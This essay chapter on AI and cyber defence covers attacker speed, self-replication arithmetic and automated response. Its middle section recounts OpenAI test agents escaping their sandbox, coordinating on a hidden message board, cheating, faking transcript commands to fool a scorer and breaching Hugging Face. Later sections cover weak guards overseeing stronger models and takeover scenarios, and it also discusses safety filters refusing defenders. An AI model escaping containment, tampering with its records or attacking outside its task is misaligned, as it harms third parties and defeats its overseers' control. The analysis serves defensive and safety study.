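In the intrusions it investigates, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures how long attackers take to get from the first computer to others on the same network. This breakout time averaged 29 minutes among criminal groups in 2025, down from about 48 the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

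Some gangs specialise in breaking into systems and then hand over access to others, such as ransomware groups. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, found that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The first gang now often installs the second gang's tools as it breaks in. Defenders still have longer than 22 seconds to respond, because the second gang has to find and encrypt the files, but they have lost the hours before the handover in which they might have noticed the first gang.

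Defenders are much slower to notice. Mandiant put the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network before being detected, at 14 days for 2025, and at 122 days for espionage. Sophos (2026), another security company, reports a median of three days across its cases. It also found that attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the system that controls accounts and permissions on many corporate networks. An intruder who controls Active Directory can usually go almost anywhere in the network.

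These companies all sell protection against the threat they are measuring, and their figures depend heavily on which cases they see. An intrusion that a company's own staff stop in ten minutes may never reach Mandiant, so Mandiant's median probably overstates how long intruders usually last. Mandiant attributes the rise in its median from 11 days to 14 largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers who get themselves hired under false identities. Sophos's median had earlier fallen from four days to two, but SecurityBrief UK reported that it fell because Sophos had added cases from customers it was already monitoring. We can therefore learn little from the year-to-year changes, but the gap between minutes and days is too large to dismiss as a result of which cases each company sees.

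Official inquiries provide a partial check on estimates of how long attackers go unnoticed. The US Government Accountability Office found that the attackers who stole personal data from the credit agency Equifax in 2017 went unnoticed for about 76 days. In Ireland, an independent review for the national health service found that a ransomware gang was inside the service's network for eight weeks before encrypting its systems in May 2021. These cases became famous because they went badly, so they can't confirm a median.

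The 2025 figures also mostly describe people using scripts and other conventional tools. Kutscher did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. AI agents don't sleep or stop to read manuals, so defenders should probably expect to have less than 29 minutes.

### An offender that copies itself

Delay costs more when the offender can multiply. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count autonomous replication among the dangerous capabilities of AI, since a system that writes good code might write code to copy itself. Whether guardians could contain such a system depends on a simple difference:

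growth rate = copying rate − removal rate

Suppose the number of copies would double every 6 hours if nobody interfered. The copying rate is then ln 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.116 per hour, so each copy makes a new one every 8.7 hours on average. The total doubles sooner because the new copies make copies too. If guardians remove each copy after 4 hours on average, the removal rate is 0.25 per hour and the population halves about every 5 hours. If removal takes 12 hours, the removal rate is 0.083 per hour and the population doubles about every 21.5 hours.

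The break-even point is 8.7 hours, when the average copy makes exactly one replacement before guardians remove it. The table starts with 1,000 copies.

| Average time to removal | Copies after one day | Copies after one week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 40 | 0 |
| 8.7 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 hours | 2,200 | 223,000 |

The model assumes that every copy, whatever its age, has the same chance of being copied or removed in any given hour. It also assumes that the offender never runs out of computers, which favours the offender, and that guardians can find every copy and never fall behind, which favours the guardians.

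Guardians who can remove only so many copies an hour face a tipping point, so a delay at the start could decide the outcome. Suppose a team can remove at most 100 copies an hour. If there are 800 copies, which produce about 92 new ones an hour, the total slowly falls. At 900 copies, which produce about 104, the total rises faster every hour, even if the team works just as hard.

Copies that guardians can't find are worse. Suppose guardians remove the copies they can see after 4 hours on average, but one new copy in 20 lands on a computer they can't inspect. The population shrinks at first because most copies are visible. But the hidden ones survive and keep copying themselves, and eventually the population doubles about every 69 hours. Removing the visible copies faster slows this growth but can't reverse it.

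Conventional computer worms have copied themselves much faster. David Moore and colleagues found that when the Slammer worm spread across the internet in January 2003, the number of copies at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. To contain it that way, guardians would have had to remove each copy within about 12 seconds. But Slammer was only 376 bytes long. A large AI model can be more than a billion times bigger and needs expensive hardware to run, which gives guardians other ways to slow it down.

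### How a slower guardian can still win

The nuclear guards in the earlier example take 3 minutes to arrive, but they still win because the doors delay the intruder for longer than that. Defenders of computer networks can build in similar delays.

Defenders can guard a chokepoint that an attack has to pass through. The Slammer worm spread through a single numbered port, and network operators protected the computers behind their routers by blocking that port, without having to clean each machine. For an AI system copying itself, the chokepoint may be the connection out of the data centre. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days if the operator caps the connection at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its models' weights, the numbers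 that make up a trained model.

An agent could avoid this cap by copying only its instructions, not its weights, and running them through stolen accounts with an AI company. It could then multiply in seconds. But every copy would depend on that company's servers, so the company could cut them all off at once if it could tell them apart from its customers.

Rate limits can also give defenders time to respond. CrowdStrike reported in August 2026 that a campaign using stolen access to AI models had made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. With a limit of 100 requests a minute, the same number would have taken about 33 hours, long enough for even a slow security team to notice. The attacker could spread the requests over many accounts, but would first have to steal those accounts.

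Another way to slow an intruder is to divide a network into segments, so that someone who takes over one computer has to break in again to reach the next part. As with doors, the delay helps only if someone has already noticed the intruder, and a weak spot can make a strong barrier useless. Whitehead and colleagues warn against putting an expensive vault door in a wall that hand tools could get through in seconds. Strong barriers inside a network have much the same problem if one administrator's password opens all of them.

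Kutscher recommends keeping backups separate from the main network's accounts, in storage that nobody can alter, because ransomware gangs now try to destroy backups before they encrypt anything. A good backup does more than delay the gang, because the hospital can restore the encrypted files. But backups don't help with stolen patient records, and in an outbreak there is no backup to restore while a vaccine is being developed.

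Kutscher also advises security teams to treat minor malware alerts as urgent, because a second gang may be about to take over. In nuclear security terms, the critical detection point has moved closer to the fence, so defenders have to detect the intruder earlier. The advice is sound on timing, but it worsens the false alarm problem, because minor alerts are the most common kind and usually lead to nothing serious. Teams can follow it only if they can respond to most minor alerts automatically.

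### Taking people out of the loop

UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, lists automated response as one of three ways AI can help defenders. People can still decide in advance what should trigger a response. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent before mid-afternoon. Regulators and exchanges agreed that rule beforehand, so no official has to make the judgement in the middle of a panic.

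Whether to act without waiting for a person depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that immediate action would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. If a human reviewer would always judge correctly but too late, acting at once is better when

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*

Suppose one alarm in a hundred is real. Responding immediately then makes sense only if a real attack would do more than 99 times as much damage as a mistaken response. If wrongly suspending an AI agent wastes $10 of work, immediate suspension makes sense whenever a real attack would do more than $990 of damage. If wrongly disconnecting a hospital's network costs $1 million, the attack would have to do more than $99 million of damage. Software can therefore take small steps, such as suspending an agent, without waiting for approval, while people decide whether to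 take drastic ones, such as disconnecting a hospital.

Sometimes a small step can allow time for a more drastic one. A program could suspend a suspicious agent for 15 minutes while an engineer looks at what it was doing. The delay helps because it starts after the alarm, as when a locked door holds up an intruder who has already been detected. Suspension works less well for an agent balancing a power grid, where a 15-minute pause may itself do damage.

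Removing people also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. A person may know that the strange traffic at 3 a.m. is a colleague moving files to a new server, and can be held responsible for a bad decision. Automatic defences can also cause outages. An offender who learns the rule can trigger it on purpose to make the guardian shut down the service the offender wanted to disrupt. But human review may help less than it seems to, given how few dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused.

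The Irish health service's antivirus software detected two of the attackers' tools on the first infected computer on March 31, 2021, more than six weeks before the attackers encrypted anything. But the software was set to record threats without blocking them, which left the decision to people, and nobody acted on the warning.

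## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents ran on OpenAI models that were being tested on hacking in a supposedly sealed environment, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and work out what had happened. Both companies and a team of outside researchers have published detailed accounts, so this is probably the best-documented case so far of defenders using AI against AI attackers.

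The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, to measure the models' full hacking ability. The table lists the main events, most of them from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
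| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4–7 | Agents crash an internal service; OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, rebuilds it and restarts its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
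| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates a new alert, stops the tests and connects its agents to the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
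| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |

### How the agents got out

The escape began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. On May 12, during training, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. Others found the note and added their own, which gave agents that were supposed to work alone a message board. By May 26, some of them were using a flaw in the same store to reach the internet. When OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, it happened to erase the messages, but the agents had a new board within days.

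*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of who took part. The three investigated for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They count roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number on the board in the thousands, which is too high. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. About 95 percent of those that did ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

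Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. They did not submit these flags because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

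The agents expected an inspection, and many looked for ways to fool it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to deter AI systems with inspections. At least a fifth of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked commands, though only in small trials.

### The intrusion

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. At 04:38 UTC the next morning, agents extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers. By 16:07 they were running their own commands there, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a shared account had far more access than it should have had, an ordinary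 mistake that helped the agents spread.

The agents' last recorded action came on July 13, about 58 hours after they first extracted secrets. Hugging Face was quick by the standards of human intrusions, for which Mandiant reports a median detection time of 14 days. But the agents had taken control in about a day, so the response came too late to meet the timing condition for anything they stole.

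The damage was small, mostly because of what the agents were looking for. They copied four private code repositories and opened five datasets about hacking tests, but Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or to the software it distributes. A ransomware gang with the same access could probably have done far more harm.

Hugging Face may also have been lucky. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process killed them. The remaining agents kept going, and Hugging Face recorded 3,892 actions that day, about half as many as the day before. The attack it still had to stop on July 13 was therefore weaker.

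### What the defensive AI did and did not do

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the breach. Language models sort the company's security alerts to separate real signs of an attack from the daily noise, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face doesn't estimate how much longer its staff would have taken to detect it without AI.

After the attack, Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, so it could reconstruct the order of the attack, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Speed matters because stolen credentials keep working until the company identifies and revokes them. The attackers had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many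 stolen secrets as Hugging Face found after decoding the traffic.

None of this kept the agents out. Hugging Face's AI did not find the flaws before the attackers did, stop the agents from spreading, or reveal whose they were. According to noze, several layers of the company's defences produced signals during the attack, but the company did not connect them or treat them as urgent enough. July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that alerts did not reach anyone that quickly on the weekend of the attack.

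The claim about hours instead of days comes from Hugging Face itself, but Wijk and colleagues had a similar experience. They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and say they could not have done the work in the time available without them. They were less happy with the quality. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third failed to make clear that a change one attacker had proposed to Hugging Face's code was malicious. Wijk and colleagues think a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

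The harm from such errors depends on the job. If an analysis agent wrongly lists a password as stolen, someone has to replace it unnecessarily, but if it misses a stolen one, the attacker can use it to get back in.

### When the models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own computers, so it did not send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

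OpenAI's filters also blocked Wijk and colleagues, although OpenAI had invited them, and they needed special access to continue. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

The complaint against such refusals is that they hinder defenders more than attackers. OpenAI's agents were running without the usual filters, and a criminal can use an open-weight model or trick a commercial one. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation, so an attacker could have got most of the withheld help elsewhere. But the refusals delayed Hugging Face during an emergency. A hospital or small business without suitable hardware or anyone who knows how to run a model like GLM-5.2 might have had no alternative.

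Even so, providers have good reasons to refuse. A request to decode attack code looks much the same whoever sends it, and if a provider helped everyone who claimed to be investigating a breach, attackers would make the same claim. GLM-5.2's success at reading logs also doesn't show that it could have carried out the attack, so commercial models may still have capabilities worth withholding. The breach itself is evidence for filters, because Wijk and colleagues think the filters that OpenAI had turned off would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, though the team did not test them. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

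Providers can avoid some of this conflict by checking who their users are. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved defenders fuller use of its models for security work. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the breach and urged other defenders to apply (OpenAI, 2026). This should help defenders who join before an attack, but a company that applies during one may have to wait, and small organisations are the least likely to have applied beforehand. Approval also makes a defender's account more valuable to steal, because the thief would gain the same fuller access.

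Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run on one's own machines before an attack. This avoids both the refusals and the need to send secrets to another company, though it costs money. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted OpenAI to pay for some of the defence and asked for $100 million worth of computing resources, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

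### Warnings that did not stop the tests

Reynald's three dimensions of a capable guardian (willingness to supervise, ability to detect and willingness to intervene) help to locate the failure. OpenAI's supervision was patchy. It already used AI to monitor the reasoning of agents that wrote code for its staff, but had paid less attention to research runs like these. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Stephen Casper of Harvard, who was surprised that OpenAI had only recently begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than each step separately.

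OpenAI detected the problem three times before the break-in. In late May a team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, responders traced an alert to agents using a message board to move around the network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package store. They took it offline, fixed the flaw and blocked some of the routes the agents had used, and the hacking tests resumed two days later.

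Intervention was therefore the weakest point. The staff who responded in June and July treated the agents' behaviour as a fault to repair or tolerate, and the July repairs left the agents free to look for another way out. Communication was also poor. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May. A more sensitive detector would have done little to fix either problem.

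OpenAI was slow again on July 19. Its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked anyone else. On July 17 it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials the agents had collected and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

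Hugging Face did better on supervision and on intervention once it understood what was happening. It was weak at turning scattered signals into an alarm that someone would answer on a weekend.

### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack. It says its filters would have marked the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. It also tested a reviewing model, similar to the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, on transcripts from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's public coding product cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1 percent of its earlier level.

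This is plausible, partly because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and a monitor that read such reasoning would have had plenty of evidence to flag. But the evidence about the filters is weak. ExploitGym consists of hacking, so a filter that flags hacking would flag agents doing their assigned work as well as agents attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have run its test with that filter blocking the models' answers.

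The result for the reviewing model is more relevant, but OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for it and tested it on agents that had no reviewer to evade. Those agents worked hard to fool a scorer that didn't exist, so they might also have tried to fool a real reviewer. The reports seem to disagree about whether they could have succeeded. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found faked commands in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

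OpenAI also says the monitoring it has introduced since July would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert two weeks before the break-in had made no difference, so this one would have helped only if staff had responded differently. A new rule may matter more. In June, staff needed a reason to stop a test. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

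### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Experts disagreed about whether the agent had "gone rogue" as soon as OpenAI admitted responsibility. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it had not, because it had done what it was asked to do, even though it cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought the word "rogue" fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malice. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

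The August reports favour Hobbhahn's view. ExploitGym's instructions limited the agents to the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon took part.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar considers the breach a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and objects to describing the agents in human terms. Better isolation would have prevented the breach, but OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a piece of software, exploited a flaw to copy the original and was rewarded. Better isolation would have contained that agent without changing what it had learned to do.

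The choice of word also affects whom people blame. If the agents only followed instructions, the company that gave those instructions is more clearly responsible. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI for computer crime, and compared the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Prosecutors might struggle to prove that OpenAI intended a break-in. European law requires developers to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty applies to models on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that carried out most of the attack.

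If a rogue AI is a misaligned system operating outside human control, these agents were rogue at least from July 8, when they regained internet access, until OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19. By July 25 OpenAI had shut down the research model entirely, which it could do because the model was still running on its own computers.

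## Stopping an AI that is more capable or already spreading

OpenAI could at least shut down its own model. Guardians have a harder job when an offender has spread to machines they don't control, or when it is more capable than any AI system they can trust. Police have long dealt with a version of the second problem, and they still catch many criminals who are cleverer than any officer looking for them.

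### How police catch clever criminals

Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, went to Harvard at 16 and later taught mathematics at Berkeley. Between 1978 and 1995 his homemade bombs killed three people, and he left investigators very little to trace. The FBI identified him only after The Washington Post printed his manifesto and his brother recognised the writing. Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, used software that hid the site's location. A tax investigator, Gary Alford, searched the web for the earliest mentions of Silk Road and found a forum user promoting it. The same user had posted Ulbricht's personal email address.

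Investigators did not have to outthink either man. They had more people, could divide up the work, and could legally demand records that companies would not show to anyone else. Bystanders such as Kaczynski's brother also came forward. Both men had to avoid mistakes for years, because a single one could be enough for the police to catch them.

Suppose an offender makes a traceable mistake on 2 percent of days. The chance of getting through 100 days without one is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. A more careful offender, who makes one on only 0.1 percent of days, has about a 90 percent chance. So does the careless offender if the crime takes only five days. Time helps the police only if the offender needs a lot of it, and even then an arrest may take years, as with Ted Kaczynski, who was caught almost 18 years after his first bomb went off.

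### What a defensive AI would keep

Greater numbers help most when the work is easy to divide. A thousand copies of a modest model can read a thousand server logs at once, and only one of them needs to find the stolen password. Numbers help much less when success depends on the single best idea. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an online chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players.

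The offending AI systems may also have an advantage in numbers. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities would be dangerous, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

Lawful access is probably the defender's most lasting advantage, because it doesn't depend on intelligence. In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Otto and SammyDMartin list money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities among the things a defensive AI might have and its opponent might lack. For example, a rogue AI would have to break in to get bank records that an investigator could get with a warrant.

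But the law also limits what the defender may do with this access. Otto and SammyDMartin consider a defensive AI working for different kinds of organisation. A private security company can protect its clients' servers but has few rights on anyone else's. A police force has wider powers, but only after someone breaks a law, and only on its own territory. An army can act abroad but risks starting a war. The AI police that Yann LeCun imagines might be unable to reach an offender that gained power through legal persuasion or while operating from a country that refused to help.

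Bystanders would still help in some cases. A technician might wonder why a data centre is drawing so much power, or a bank clerk might question a payment. The offender's fellow AI agents seem less likely to report it, given how many of those on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

A defensive AI can take advantage of another AI's mistakes only if it can recognise them. If a chess grandmaster blunders, a beginner playing against them won't notice. Researchers can measure how much a weaker AI system misses when it watches a stronger one.

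### Weaker guards in four games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games against each other as guards and as "Houdinis", which try to defeat the guards' oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the guard inspects a program for hidden harmful behaviour. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping, and a third model narrates what happens.

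The researchers took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. If a player's rating is *D* points below the opponent's, the player's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

At a gap of 400 points this is 1/11, or about 9 percent. But general ability may matter more for one role than for the other. Engels and colleagues therefore rated each model separately in each role, and used those ratings to estimate how often guards would succeed against an offender with a general rating 400 points higher.

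| Game | Estimated success of the guards | Who gained from greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | The judge, but not the debaters |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides, the villagers more |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides, the offender more |
| Wargames | 9.4% | The guard, but hardly the offender |

Debate's higher success rate of 51.7 percent is close to useless, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Success rates generally fall further as the capability gap widens. The guards' low score in Wargames is striking because a stronger offender gained so little there, so the weaker guards were presumably just bad at the task.

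These estimates already allow for a technique meant to narrow the gap. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that goes well, the stronger model becomes the trusted one and oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the technique helps only where the task favours guards. If the task favours neither side and the offender is 400 points stronger, the guards succeed 9 percent of the time in one stage. With an intermediate model halfway between, they have to win two contests at 24 percent each, or about 6 percent overall. If the task favours guards by 400 points, with the same gap, they succeed 50 percent of the time in one stage and 58 percent of the time in two stages at 76 percent each.

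In Backdoor Code, the stronger models scored higher because more of their flaws worked. They were no better at hiding a working flaw from the guard. This is mildly reassuring, but the flaws were simple, and a person would often have spotted them. Engels and colleagues also told the models to misbehave, so the models were only acting out an escape, which is very different from a real one.

The games mostly tested the guard's own judgement. A developer's monitor can do better because it can be allowed to read more, such as the other model's chain of thought. GPT-4o caught far more of a stronger model's cheating when it had that access. Access can therefore make up for some of a guard's lack of ability, at least while the stronger model writes its plans down.

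Engels and colleagues also calculate a half-life for human control, which is how long it takes for the chance that humans are still in control to fall to 50 percent. If each new generation of AI had a 10 percent chance of escaping for good, the half-life would be between six and seven generations.

### Byrnes's argument that good AI could lose

Before anyone ran these games, Steven Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) would fail to protect the world from a dangerous AGI in many scenarios, even if the safe systems were powerful. AGI here means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Byrnes considers a case where some developers learn to build safe AGI and others then lose control of a dangerous one.

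Byrnes first argues that the offense-defense balance may strongly favour the attacker. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* gives an extreme example of an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would need enormous numbers of sealed buildings to survive, while the AI would need no such protection because it doesn't breathe. Poison gas is less one-sided between human armies because it endangers both.

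One reply is that technology sometimes shifts the balance towards defence. A comment on *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* gives the example of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets safely. People widely assumed this was impossible until the method was invented in the 1970s, and without it much less of the economy would be online. Defenders can get lucky in this way, but the example doesn't help them protect the air supply. A better reply to the poisoned air is that an AI needs power stations, chip factories and repairs. Until machines can provide all of these without people, an AI that killed everyone would destroy itself.

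Byrnes also worries that people may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it act forcefully. Their caution would be sensible, but an out-of-control AGI doesn't have to wait for permission. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by agreeing in advance on what a defensive AI may do in an emergency, though they wouldn't yet know what the emergency would look like.

Good AGIs may also lack resources for defense, because their owners will want them to do other work, such as designing drugs and answering customers. An out-of-control system can put everything it acquires into winning. However, lawful owners start with nearly all of the world's computing power. They could still lose by reacting too slowly.

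If good AGIs can't reliably defeat bad ones, somebody has to prevent the bad ones from being created. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough, which leaves only extreme measures. One is to prevent by force the creation of any AGI. Another is to hand the world's defence to friendly AGIs that would not let people correct them or switch them off. The last is to build an immense defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these. Safe and powerful AGI is difficult to build, responsible people will hesitate to use it aggressively, and a small error in such a plan could be disastrous.

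*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* adds a scenario in which better network security makes little difference. Somebody tells an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, improve its own intelligence and come back with new weapons. The factories could be underground. This could get around a guardian that watches only computer networks, but the factories would need ore, electricity and machine parts. Like Ulbricht, the AGI would have to avoid mistakes for as long as the work took, and many people would have a chance to notice one.

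Much of Byrnes's argument depends on how strong the first out-of-control system is. Otto and SammyDMartin describe a "blitz", in which an AI attacks early even though it will probably lose. It might expect its developer to replace it within months, or overestimate its chances. Defenders could beat such a system and learn from the attack, as they did on a small scale after the breach at Hugging Face. That makes them less likely to lose to the first out-of-control system than Byrnes's argument suggests. But guardians should worry most about an AI patient enough to wait, because it wouldn't give them the warning that an early attack does.

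### Making the world more difficult to attack

In the hopeful case, people can protect their most important systems well enough that even a very intelligent attacker would struggle. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, point out that a superintelligent AI would still have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. They imagine Alice and Bob, who want to keep a message secret from an AI called AIvan. As AIvan grows more capable, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray radio signals, adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

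A one-time pad shifts every letter of the message by a secret random amount, and Alice and Bob never use the same amounts again. If AIvan intercepts three scrambled letters, one possible set of shifts turns them into CAT and another, equally likely, turns them into DOG. AIvan can't work out which is right, however intelligent it is. Most encryption gives a weaker guarantee, because it relies on mathematical problems that nobody has yet found a fast way to solve.

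AIvan could still try to persuade Bob to reveal the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve anything important. An AI with a 10 percent chance of persuading any one official has a one in 10,000 chance of persuading four, provided they decide independently. If the same forged emergency order would convince either all four or none, the chance is still 10 percent.

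Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as a hypothesis to test, and expect safeguards to slow and expose an attacker more than to keep it out forever. That aim is reasonable, but human attackers already get past many safeguards of this kind. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. Protecting one message is also much easier than protecting every power grid, water plant and laboratory.

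Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a broader case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI leads to either utopia or human extinction by 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. The criticism is fair if many groups have strong AI systems and some of them are trustworthy. It is weaker if the misaligned AI or its allies design the defences, since they could leave flaws in them.

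Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that it may be fine for weaker AI systems to be misaligned, but that the most powerful ones must not be. LeCun would agree, since he also wants the good side to have the smarter machines, but the two disagree about how likely that is.

Otto and SammyDMartin favour many overlapping defences, so that one layer catches what another misses. In their fictional example, an AI that runs a logistics network passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself. Separate monitors detect unusual network traffic and excessive use of computing power, and a crisis team cuts the AI off. The example explains the idea well but isn't evidence that it works, because the writers chose which layers would succeed. They also identify the main weakness, which is that strong defences elsewhere don't matter if an attacker can take over by winning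 in a single domain. They conclude that the overall balance between offence and defence is uncertain.

### Who is attacking?

RAND, the American research organisation, has examined what a government might do if such defences failed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise run four times, with participants playing the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and are spreading around the world.

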